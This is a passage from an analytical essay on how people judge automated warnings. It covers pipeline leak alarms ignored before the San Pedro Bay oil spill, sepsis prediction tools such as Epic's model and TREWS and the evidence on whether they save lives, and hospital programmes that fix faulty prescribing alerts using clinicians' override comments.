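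Finding no oil in the night search should have changed their minds very little. Suppose the controller thought after the manual test that a leak was 90% likely, and that a boat crew had a 30% chance of finding an existing slick in the dark. Finding nothing would lower the probability of a leak only to about 86%. The authorities had already decided against searching that night, partly because oil is hard to detect in the dark. A passing vessel's crew had reported a two-mile-long sheen at 6:30 p.m., and a satellite image taken at 6:58 p.m. showed a possible slick less than three miles from the pipeline. Both reports reached the National Response Center, which collects spill reports, but it did not know where the oil came from and had no duty to tell Beta.

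### An alarm with no recorded history

A controller needs to know how often a leak alarm signals a real leak (its positive predictive value) to judge how seriously to take it. The night-shift controller told the NTSB that he had seen false leak alarms before. The day-shift controller said that he had taken the first alarm for a loss of communication, because "it happens to us all the time". But investigators found no correlation between communication alarms and leak alarms in the alarm data. The day-shift controller had apparently let nuisance communication alarms lower his trust in leak alarms, instead of judging each function separately, as Lee and See advise.

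Beta's procedure, like federal rules, required staff to record and review false alarms every month. According to PHMSA, the company said it regularly re-evaluated its alarms but kept no records of doing so. The controllers therefore had to rely on memory, and could easily confuse the rarer leak alarms with the frequent communication alarms.

The NTSB counts eight alarms that night, treating each series as one, while PHMSA counts 83 separate signals. The larger number makes the controllers look more negligent, but the 83 signals were not independent pieces of evidence. If water or a bad meter had misled the software once, it would probably have kept causing the same error.

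### Responsibility for the restarts

The controllers formally had the final decision, with the authority to shut down the pipeline and written orders to do so. But the NTSB attributes their response mainly to Beta's "insufficient training". The controllers had learned on the job, without a simulator or any formal instruction in the leak detection system. The day-shift controller recalled periodic drills for responding to a leak. Beta's own procedure required staff to practise the emergency shutdown every year, but the company had no records showing that they had done so in the previous five years.

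The controllers' experience did not make up for their lack of practice. The night-shift controller had worked in offshore production for more than 43 years, and the day-shift controller had more than 13 years on this pipeline. Neither had learned, even in a simulation, what a major leak looks like from the control room. Bainbridge's warning about operators who must take over in rare emergencies applies to them. The day-shift controller had slept only about two hours before his shift. The NTSB thinks fatigue probably affected him but didn't cause the wrong response, since his colleague agreed with it.

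Training in how the software worked would have helped them interpret the alarm, but they didn't need to interpret it to follow the procedure. More troublingly, according to the PHMSA notice, the night-shift controller told investigators that controllers had been taught to clear alarms by turning the pumps off and on, and that he had done this many times. Beta had no written procedure for it. If the alarm had usually cleared without any sign of oil, the staff had good reason to think the practice was safe and the written rule was excessive.

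More senior staff didn't correct the mistake either. The supervisor knew about the alarms from about 7:15 p.m. and the superintendent from soon afterwards, and the pumps started five more times. According to PHMSA, the superintendent told the controller by telephone to put the leak detection system into "sleep" mode, which disables its alarms and is only for maintenance, according to the software's manual. The controller had never done this, and Beta's procedures didn't list the superintendent among those who could direct a controller. As in Skitka's two-person crews, the additional people didn't provide an independent check.

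The NTSB's conclusion that a prompt shutdown would have significantly reduced the spill is sound, because the pumps ran for hours after the alarm, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. The NTSB compares the 588 barrels spilled with about 34 barrels released in the first five minutes after the alarm. The 34-barrel figure was the software's estimate, and it implies a leak of about 400 barrels an hour, more than 20 times the loss in the manual test. PHMSA notes that such estimates become more accurate with time.

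### Penalties and changes

Federal prosecutors charged Beta, its parent Amplify Energy and the subsidiary that owned the pipeline with a single misdemeanour count of negligently discharging oil, a violation of the Clean Water Act. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, in *3 Companies Agree to Plead Guilty to Federal Offense* (2022), the companies agreed to plead guilty and to pay a $7.1 million fine and about $5.8 million in compensation to federal programmes.

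PHMSA separately alleged ten violations and proposed a penalty of about $3.4 million. As of October 2023, Amplify maintained that it had committed no violations and that PHMSA should withdraw the penalty or reduce it substantially, although Beta accepted the proposed changes to its training and procedures. Amplify thus admitted in criminal court that it had negligently spilled oil, but denied that its control room had broken the pipeline regulations.

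Before restarting the line in April 2023, Beta installed a leak detection system designed for the oil in this pipeline and trained its crews to use it. It also spent about $180,000 on better communications equipment, which Amplify credits with greatly reducing communication alarms. The company planned to add a third control operator to each crew for a three-year trial, which would make exhausting extra shifts less likely.

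The plea agreements also require the companies to report every leak alarm to regulators, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Pipeline operators agree to plead guilty in Orange County oil spill* (2022). This creates the outside record that was missing in 2021 and makes it harder for a control room to dismiss an alarm without anyone else knowing. But it gives the companies a reason to set the alarm limits higher, because they must now report every false alarm.

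### The spills at Main Pass and Marshall

In November 2023, a pipeline in the Main Pass area off Louisiana released about 1.1 million gallons of crude oil, roughly 45 times as much as the San Pedro Bay leak. For more than 11 hours, the control system showed data indicating a leak but raised no alert, according to the NTSB's *Third Coast Infrastructure LLC Crude Oil Release*. The controller doubted the data's accuracy and didn't shut down the line.

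The missing alert does not fully explain the delay. The controller noticed pressure changes about 45 minutes into his shift, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *NTSB says company failed to shut down oil pipeline* (2025), but the shutdown came nearly 13 hours after the pressure dropped. Nothing in the system marked when he had to act on the readings. The operator has since added a leak alarm with a limit based on past flow patterns. An alarm would have made the problem harder to overlook, but the San Pedro Bay controllers had one and still took about as long to stop pumping for good.

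PHMSA sent the operator a notice of probable violation on 31 December 2025, proposing a $9.6 million fine, the largest it had ever proposed, according to S&P Global. The agency also wanted a plan to protect the pipeline from shifting ground, which had pulled a fitting loose.

The NTSB groups these two accidents with a third. In 2010, a pipeline at Marshall, Michigan, released 843,000 gallons into wetlands after controllers misinterpreted both the data and the alarms, which delayed the shutdown. The three spills show that trained, experienced people can explain away a correct warning for hours. They can't establish how often this happens, because the sample is small and investigators study only the cases that ended badly, not those in which controllers kept pumping after an alarm and were right.

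### Requiring a shutdown at the first alarm

One remedy is to take the decision away from the controller and require a shutdown whenever the software reports a leak. Beta already had this rule, but its staff didn't follow it. For the rule to work, a company has to enforce it and drill staff in it, or let the software stop the pumps itself, as Beta's system did when the pressure fell very low.

Such a rule can be justified even if most alarms are false. Suppose, for illustration, that only one leak alarm in 50 is real, and that a prompt shutdown would avoid half of the $160 million in damage from a spill like this one. Stopping at every alarm would then save an average of $1.6 million per alarm, and would be worthwhile if each stop cost less than that. A controller could therefore be 98% sure that an alarm is false and still be wrong to keep pumping.

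Needless shutdowns have drawbacks besides lost deliveries. Stopping and starting the pumps changes the pressure in the pipe, and the NTSB found that pressure fluctuations in normal operation had made the crack grow. Frequent stops might therefore worsen hidden damage. Staff who must shut down dozens of times for nothing are also likely to look for ways around the rule. Managers could reduce the number of stops by raising the alarm limits, but more oil would then escape before each alarm, and whoever sets the limits would be making the judgment instead of the controller on duty.

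Operators need a rule for restarting a pipeline as well as one for stopping it. The controllers stopped the pump after every alarm, sometimes within a minute or two, but most of the harm came from the seven decisions to restart it, which they made when they had failed to find a leak. A stricter rule would keep the valves closed until someone had positive evidence that the line was sound, and would leave the decision to restart to a person outside the shift.

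Such evidence might have been fairly easy to get. The first alarm came almost two and a half hours before sunset, and the boat crew later needed only about an hour of daylight to find the slick. Another vessel's crew saw oil at 6:13 p.m., while it was still light. Shutting off the pumps would have left less oil to see, so an evening search might have missed it, but the line could have stayed shut until morning.

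US rules, as PHMSA quoted them in 2023, don't require operators to shut down a pipeline at the first leak alarm. Operators must write and follow their own emergency procedures, which cover steps such as shutting down a line or reducing its pressure. They must also train their controllers, review false alarms monthly and check at least once a year that controllers have enough time to analyse and react to alarms. PHMSA can penalise a company for breaking its own procedures, so an operator that writes a strict shutdown rule takes on a legal risk that it could avoid with a vaguer one.

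Operators must report a spill within an hour of "confirmed discovery", which the rules define as the time when they can reasonably determine that a reportable event has occurred, even from a preliminary evaluation. PHMSA argues that the first alarms and the software's estimate of 34 barrels gave Beta enough information to determine this, but Beta's contractor did not report the spill until 17 hours later. In its accident report, described by Insurance Journal (2021), Beta credited the leak detection system with helping to detect the leak but dated the discovery to 8 a.m. the next day, when the contractor saw the oil. If PHMSA is right, the one-hour reporting period can begin with an alarm that the controller on duty believes is false.

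## Sepsis warnings that doctors ignored and sepsis warnings they used

The San Pedro Bay controllers had no record of how often their leak alarm was right. Hospitals can estimate this for sepsis warnings, because their records show which patients the software flagged and which later met the criteria for sepsis. Hospital staff responded very differently to two American warning systems. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in 2023. At five Johns Hopkins hospitals, clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts from the TREWS system.

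### Why sepsis is hard to predict and to count

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Early antibiotics improve the chance of survival, so a warning a few hours before a doctor would have noticed could save a life. But the early signs, such as fever, fast breathing and confusion, have many other causes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who led the best-known test of Epic's software, says doctors can be certain of sepsis only afterwards.

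Sepsis cases are difficult to count even in retrospect. Researchers often use the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires organ damage around the time of a suspected infection. In practice, they usually treat an infection as suspected if a doctor took a culture and gave antibiotics, so the count depends partly on what doctors did. If nobody recognised or treated a patient's sepsis, an alert about that patient counts as a false alarm. An alert can also be counted as correct because it prompted a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics.

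### The first Epic model

More than half of US hospitals use software from Epic Systems, which released its sepsis model in 2018. The model calculates a new risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. Singh's team examined 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan from 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the stays with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so clinicians would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to the first alert for each.

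The model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic had reported 76% to 83%. Singh attributes the gap to how Epic built the model. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. It could therefore score well by detecting that a doctor was already worried, even though an alert would not help the doctor at that point.

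Only 183 of the sepsis patients the software flagged had not received timely antibiotics, or about one for every 38 flagged stays. If checking a flagged patient takes five minutes, staff would spend just over three hours for each patient whose treatment the alert might have brought forward. That could be worthwhile, but only if the ward has enough staff time.

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study and argued that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have missed even more cases. Results also varied between hospitals, so Michigan's was not typical of all of them. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the first model produced scores from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83% on the same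 ranking measure.

### What changed in the second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. Clinicians saw the new version's alerts, while the old version ran silently on the same patients.

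The new version was better at every site. It ranked patients correctly 82% to 92% of the time, compared with 65% to 84% for the old one. When both were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. In the cases it caught, its first warning came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering a culture, so it does more than detect their suspicion.

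However, a hospital can't simply copy another's settings. The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so Michigan would miss many more cases with Emory's threshold. The model also can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria in that period, and Wong and colleagues excluded them from the accuracy figures. With them included, a threshold set to catch 60% of cases would catch only about 42%.

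The alerts may also seem less accurate to a busy doctor than they do in these figures. The 13% to 26% range counts each patient once, and an alert counts as correct if sepsis develops at any later point in the stay. When Wong and colleagues instead counted every score above the threshold, only one in 21 to 35 was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts but wouldn't make them more accurate.

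Because the alerts were live, they may have influenced which patients had cultures and antibiotics, and so which ones counted as having sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, which suggests the effect was small. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### How clinicians respond to TREWS

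Johns Hopkins researchers developed TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System. It shows an icon in the patient list instead of a pop-up that interrupts other work. When a clinician clicks the icon, a page opens with the measurements the software used, and stars mark the most important ones. The doctor can confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until there is more information, and can order treatment from the same page. Nurses have their own section for assessing the patient and can pass the alert to a doctor.

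*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports results from two years at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 53% of alerts within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

| | Epic, first version, Michigan | Epic, second version, four systems | TREWS, five hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits or stays | 38,455 | 227,091 | 469,419 |
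| Sepsis cases flagged | 33% | 60% (set by researchers) | 82% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% | 13–26% | 25% |
| All patients flagged | 18% | About 5–19% | 7% |

The columns are only roughly comparable, because the researchers defined sepsis differently and studied different patients. In the AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, Albert Wu, a co-author of the TREWS research, said that most earlier systems were wrong far more often than right, which undermined confidence. But by the researchers' own criteria, about three-quarters of the patients TREWS flagged did not have sepsis. Clinicians evidently don't need most alerts to be correct to look at them. It probably helps that TREWS flags few patients and that clinicians can easily dismiss an alert.

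### Whether prompt confirmation saved lives

Sepsis patients flagged by TREWS had 18.7% lower mortality if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*. That figure is a relative reduction, adjusted for differences between patients. The first antibiotic order for patients with promptly confirmed alerts also came about 1.85 hours earlier.

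The comparison can't show that the alert saved anyone, because clinicians didn't confirm alerts at random. As Freethink notes, patients whose alerts went unanswered may have had a small or overwhelmed care team, which could harm them with or without the software. Alerts are also easier to confirm when sepsis is obvious. Clinicians using TREWS were more likely to dismiss a correct alert if the patient lacked typical symptoms or was severely ill in other ways, and such patients may be more likely to die.

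Suppose 700 patients have typical sepsis and a 10% risk of death, while 300 have a confusing illness and a 20% risk. Doctors promptly confirm 80% of the typical cases and half of the confusing ones, and the alert has no effect on anyone's treatment. Mortality would still be about 20% lower among the confirmed patients (12.1%) than among the rest (15.2%).

The TREWS researchers adjusted for many factors in the records, such as severity and symptoms, but they couldn't adjust for what doctors saw at the bedside and never entered. The antibiotics result is also partly circular, because a doctor who dismisses an alert has decided that the patient doesn't have sepsis and is unlikely to order antibiotics for it. When the researchers compared all promptly evaluated alerts, confirmed or dismissed, with the rest, the difference in antibiotic timing shrank from 1.85 hours to 1.12. That comparison avoids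 some of the circularity, but not the problem of overwhelmed teams.

The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* says that a trial "showed reduced sepsis mortality" with TREWS, a stronger claim than an observational study can support. It also credits the involvement of nurses and doctors in the design, but says that TREWS and Epic's model differ in too many ways for a single explanation. Johns Hopkins and some of the researchers have a financial interest in the company that licenses TREWS, which is another reason to want an independent randomised trial.

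### Randomised trials of sepsis alerts

The largest randomised test, the SCREEN trial, used a much simpler rule. It gave an alert when at least two of three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state) appeared within 12 hours. All the wards, in five Saudi hospitals, began with the alerts hidden. According to the protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, another five wards chosen at random were to switch to visible alerts every two months. A bedside nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge the visible alerts.

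Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises intensive-care research, summarises the results for 60,055 patients. In wards with visible alerts, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% in wards with hidden alerts. After adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

The adjustment was necessary because every ward switched from hidden to visible alerts, so the visible-alert group included more patients from later in the COVID-19 pandemic. On admission, 11.8% of that group had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of the hidden-alert group, and more had weakened immune systems. The alerts could therefore have reduced deaths even though the crude death rates were equal. But the entire estimated benefit depends on how well the statistical model separates the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic.

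HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) presented the benefit as established. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* objected that the crude death rates were almost the same and that the trial counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home and died a week later was recorded as a survivor. That is a serious weakness in a trial for a life-threatening illness, although it affects both groups.

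The adjusted results also include possible harms. Visible alerts were associated with 24% higher odds of an emergency call for a patient in collapse, 20% higher odds of starting dialysis and 30% higher odds of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic use. However, fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure. The estimates of harm and of the reduction in deaths depend on similar corrections for the pandemic, so anyone who accepts the reduction has reason to take the harms seriously too.

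Smaller trials haven't settled whether alerts save lives. Seven randomised trials published up to mid-2024 included 3,409 sepsis patients. The pooled results showed 16% lower odds of death with alerts, but the confidence interval runs from 40% lower to 18% higher. In the four trials that measured time to antibiotics, patients received them only about five minutes sooner on average. A trial of a machine-learning alert in a Thai emergency department found a clearer change in treatment. The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under ordinary care.

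### How clinicians came to trust TREWS

Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses at a 285-bed community hospital, all of whom had used TREWS for at least six months. The hospital's previous alert had followed a fixed rule and repeatedly interrupted staff, even after a doctor had recorded that the patient didn't have sepsis. One doctor called it "irritating". The previous alert set a low standard, which may explain some of the enthusiasm for TREWS.

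Few of the clinicians understood how TREWS worked. Some believed that it checked measurements against fixed limits, as the old alert did, but it had learned combinations of risk factors from past patients. Their limited understanding didn't trouble them much. Many had started using TREWS because a colleague or head of department recommended it, or because they had read about how the developers tested it. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in those tests resembled their own, which was a sensible question given how much Epic's model varied between hospitals.

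Clinicians then formed a working idea of when the software was useful by watching how it behaved with different kinds of patient. Usage data from the five hospitals fit this account, since clinicians who had recently responded to an alert were 22% more likely to evaluate the next one within three hours. But clinicians who liked the software from the start would also respond more often, so the figure doesn't prove that experience built their trust.

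The TREWS clinicians also valued their freedom to disagree with the alert. They saw themselves as responsible for the diagnosis and said they would follow their own judgment if it conflicted with the alert. One doctor said an alert might suggest another diagnosis, but that this was different from being swayed by it. Such statements are weak evidence of independence, because participants in the heart-sound experiment deferred to failing software. Several of the TREWS clinicians worried that colleagues would follow the tool instead of assessing patients.

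Doctors said they wanted to check a warning against something they could see in the patient, so the developers delayed each alert until there was a sign of organ damage. This gives up some of the advance notice that makes sepsis prediction attractive. But a doctor who can't find anything wrong is likely to dismiss an early alert, and may never connect it to the patient's condition if the patient deteriorates later. The hospital also added a feedback button for questions about the software's behaviour, which is simpler than the override comments that other hospitals have used to fix prescribing rules.

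The clinicians suggested that trial results might persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, as might dismissing an alert and later learning that the patient had sepsis. Their answers describe only one hospital, and those who agreed to an interview may have liked TREWS more than those who didn't reply.

### Whether frequent use shows calibrated trust

High use shows that clinicians responded to the software, but their trust is calibrated only if they also treat correct and false alerts differently. In the SCREEN trial, doctors acknowledged 72% of the visible alerts, but only 14% of the patients with an alert had a lactate test, a standard check for severe sepsis, within 12 hours. Many may not have needed the test. But if the software requires an acknowledgement, we can't tell from the number of acknowledgements whether doctors examined the patient or just wanted to dismiss the message.

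Low use is just as ambiguous. The 13% acknowledgement rate for Epic's model might reflect alert fatigue or a reasonable judgment that most alerts were false or came too late. Ignoring an alert did no harm when the doctor was already treating the patient, but doctors who ignored every alert without looking would have missed the occasional patient whom nobody else had noticed.

Clinicians' agreement with alerts is more informative if researchers compare it across correct and incorrect alerts. Clinicians using TREWS confirmed 71% of the alerts they evaluated for patients who met the researchers' criteria for sepsis. The published counts imply that they confirmed about 25% of those they evaluated for other patients, so they were not simply agreeing with the software. The difference probably overstates how well they told correct alerts from incorrect ones, because confirming an alert tends to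 lead to the antibiotics and cultures that help a patient meet the criteria.

The errors were still substantial. In one group of sepsis patients who later received a full course of antibiotics, doctors had dismissed 712 of the 2,463 alerts they evaluated promptly, or 29%, though some of these patients may not yet have had sepsis when the doctor looked. Doctors also dismissed correct alerts more often on evening and night shifts, even after adjustment for the patients' condition. Unless TREWS is less reliable at night, the time of day should not affect how much doctors trust it. Workload is a likely explanation, since dismissing an alert may be quicker than assessing the patient and completing the record.

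TREWS records each dismissal, so a hospital could tell doctors what happened to those patients afterwards. This would provide the feedback that was missing from the heart-sound experiment. Doctors would also need to hear about the alerts they had been right to dismiss. If they heard only about the sepsis they had missed, they would have good reason to confirm almost every alert, and more patients would receive antibiotics they didn't need.

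## Prescribing alerts corrected through users' complaints

A hospital that records dismissed warnings, as Johns Hopkins does with TREWS, can use those records to correct the software as well as to teach its doctors. Two American hospital groups have done this with prescribing alerts, which appear when a doctor orders a drug that may harm the patient, and with similar reminders about tests and vaccines. Doctors override most of these alerts, and some type an angry comment when they do.

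### From a rule to an override

Suppose a patient takes the blood thinner warfarin, and a doctor orders the painkiller ibuprofen for a sore knee. Together the two drugs raise the risk of bleeding. The hospital's software has a rule for this, made up of a list of blood thinners, a list of painkillers and a warning message. When the doctor enters the order, the software compares it with the patient's medication list, finds a match and shows the warning in a pop-up. The doctor can cancel the order, choose another painkiller or override the alert. To override it, the doctor usually picks a reason from a menu, such as "Will monitor", or types one.

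The rule works properly only if its lists are correct. The alert fires needlessly if the list of painkillers includes a skin gel that barely enters the bloodstream, and doesn't fire when it should if the list omits a new product. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults of this kind, some causing false alarms and others stopping needed alerts.

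Menus of override reasons often reveal little about why doctors overrode an alert. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2020) found 177 reasons at ten US sites, many of them unrelated to drug interactions. One site offered three and another 100. In two Saudi hospitals, staff gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. For another 43.3%, they chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that someone overrode the alert. They typed their own text 13,461 times, but 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as one letter repeated.

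### How many overrides are mistakes

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* counted 850,672 medication alerts of all types in one record system in 2023, and staff overrode 98% of them.

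Studies differ far more on how many of these overrides were mistakes. In the studies O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. The type of alert probably explains some of this variation. AHRQ PSNet, the US health care quality agency's patient safety site, summarises a study of nearly 340,000 overrides at one hospital. Nearly all the overrides of duplicate-drug and allergy alerts were appropriate, but most overrides of warnings about a patient's kidneys or age were not.

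An alert can also be right about the drugs but useless for the patient. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* rated most alerts at one hospital as correct in content, but many as irrelevant to the patient's situation. For example, the ibuprofen alert is medically sound, but if the patient stopped taking warfarin last month and nobody updated the medication list, the doctor is right to override it.

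Override rates also depend on how hard the software makes it to continue past an alert. At a hospital described in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1%. The hospital used stronger alerts for more serious problems, so these figures reflect both the seriousness of the problem and the force of the alert.

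For these reasons, a high override rate is poor evidence of alert fatigue. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure fatigue. Ray Wilson (2026) examined 22 reviews and found that only one defined it in a way others could measure. A British survey cited in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* provides more direct evidence. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than ten. But busier wards may both produce more alerts and make nurses more tired.

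It is also unclear how much harm the overrides do. Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review looked at what happened to patients. In Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?*, Melissa Baysari, who studies digital medicine management, says there is limited evidence that alerts change practice or improve outcomes, particularly in hospitals.

### Finding broken alerts in angry comments

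At Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, a student researcher noticed that some of the comments left with overridden alerts sounded furious. The group kept the comments for audits, but nobody who could fix the alerts was reading them. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then checked whether the complaints were justified (*Cranky comments*, 2019).

Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules produced at least one alert, and 120 of them received ten or more comments. For each of these, a researcher read up to 50 comments and compared them with the patients' records and the rule's logic. A second researcher checked the findings. They classed 62 rules as broken, meaning the alert fired at least once when it shouldn't have under the rule's stated logic. Another 13 worked as written but didn't account for an important fact in the patient's record.

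That makes 75 faulty rules, or 27% of all the rules in use. A rule counted as broken if it misfired even once, so the figure doesn't mean that 27% of alerts were wrong. But the researchers didn't check the 162 rules with few or no comments, so they probably missed some faults.

The comments often identified the fault. One alert recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, to doctors whose patients were already taking one called carvedilol. The software classed carvedilol as an "alpha/beta blocker", a category the alert's rule didn't include. One doctor commented, "you are stupid". Another alert recommended blood tests for patients taking cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system, but also fired for patients who used cyclosporine only as eye drops and didn't need the tests.

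Aaron and colleagues also tested ways to decide which rules to investigate first. Picking 20 of the 120 rules at random would yield about 12 faulty ones. The 20 rules with the most comments per alert included only eight. Ranking rules by how many of their comments contained signs of frustration, identified from a list of words and punctuation, put 16 faulty rules in the top 20. A statistical classifier trained on hand-labelled comments found 17. The content of complaints was therefore a much better guide than their number to which rules needed repair.

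Partners didn't adopt the classifier, because the 120 rules received about 55 comments a day, averaging 25 characters each, and a person could read them all. The team that maintains the alerts now gets a daily email with every comment from the previous 24 hours, and the software highlights the angry ones. *Why do users override alerts?* describes how other researchers have since used a language model to summarise such comments. This may help hospitals that receive too many to read.

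### Alerts that stop firing

Doctors can complain about an alert only if they see it. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, found that faults in this kind of software are widespread and often last a long time, and that alerts that fail to fire are particularly hard to detect. The causes they list include changes to codes, software upgrades and accidental edits. For example, if a hospital's drug database gives warfarin a new code, a rule that looks for the old one will never find a match. A doctor who orders ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin then sees no pop-up and has no reason to suspect that one is missing. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found that the same kinds of fault recur across hospitals and record systems.

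Partners therefore also tracks how often each rule fires and watches for changes to the rules and codes. A sudden drop in firings can reveal an alert that has stopped working, but not a rule that has been wrong since it was written, because its firing rate never changes. Users' comments can expose such a rule if it produces false alarms. If it has never fired for some group of patients, neither comments nor monitoring will expose the error, and someone has to enter a fictional patient who should trigger the alert and check whether it appears.

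### Vanderbilt's Clickbusters programme

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville asked its staff to look for bad alerts rather than wait for complaints, as Partners did. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes the programme, called Clickbusters. Before it began in 2020, the hospital's 419 alerts fired 488,425 times a week. Staff accepted 1.5% of those firings, and 9.1% of the 42,982 that interrupted their work.

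Volunteers, including doctors, nurses and pharmacists, each chose one or more alerts and followed a ten-step review. They read each alert's logic and history, checked how often staff accepted it, and sampled cases in which staff had not accepted it. They also checked the medical evidence and discussed possible changes with the affected departments. They or the hospital's software staff then tested and released the new version. The programme's sponsors ruled on the recommended changes or passed them to a clinical committee, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (2022).

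In two three-month rounds, 24 people reviewed 84 alerts. They changed 42, turned off ten and left 32 unchanged. The alerts fired 71,227 fewer times a week as a result, a fall of about 15%. That figure accounts for the change in firings among unmodified alerts, which matters because the first round coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

Changing one unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness avoided 40,813 firings, while the other 51 changes together avoided about 30,400. The volunteer who handled that alert was a primary care doctor with no certification in building alerts, so the largest gain came from a user's knowledge that the alert was pointless rather than from technical expertise.

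At least 28,000 of the avoided firings must have been messages that staff could ignore without a click, because fewer than 43,000 alerts a week interrupted anyone to begin with. The hospital's news article is wrong to describe all the avoided firings as "interruptive", and the relief was smaller than readers would infer from the headline number.

Clickbusters was also a contest, with a "golden mouse" trophy, gift cards of up to $250 and a separate prize for removing the most clicks. The scoring gave more points for evaluating a change than for any other stage, which encouraged volunteers to check their work. McCoy and colleagues reported how often the alerts fired, but not whether fewer patients came to harm or whether any of the revised alerts missed a danger that the old version would have caught.

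### From a complaint to a checked repair

Partners and Vanderbilt together describe most of what a hospital needs to fix an alert safely after a user complains. The full process would run as follows.

1. A doctor overrides an alert and types a comment, and the software sends it to the team that maintains the alerts, with the doctor's name and a link to the patient's record.
2. A named member of the team opens the record and decides whether the rule misfired, ignored something important or worked as intended.
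3. That person runs a corrected rule on past orders and lists every alert that it would add or remove.
4. The team releases the new rule and keeps the old one in case it has to switch back.
5. The team tells the doctor who complained, and everyone else who sees the alert, what has changed.
6. Over the following months, the team looks for dangerous orders that the new rule fails to flag.

Doctors at Partners received an alert when a patient on digoxin, a heart drug, had a potassium level below 3.0 or had gone 90 days without a potassium test. The alert misfired when the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed" for a spoiled blood sample. The team changed the rule so that it fired only for a numeric result below 3.0, and weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474.

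If that description is literal, the repair also removed the second half of the warning, because a patient with no potassium test in 90 days has no numeric result, just like a patient whose only sample was spoiled. Some of the 503 alerts that disappeared each week may therefore have been useful reminders to repeat the test. Aaron and colleagues report the drop in alerts as the result of the repair, but the drop alone doesn't show whether the lost alerts were false.

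### What overrides can't tell the repair team

Suppose a rule triggers 1,000 alerts a month, 100 for dangerous orders and 900 for harmless ones. Doctors override 40 of the 100 alerts for dangerous orders and 840 of the 900 for harmless ones. Another 50 dangerous orders trigger no alert.

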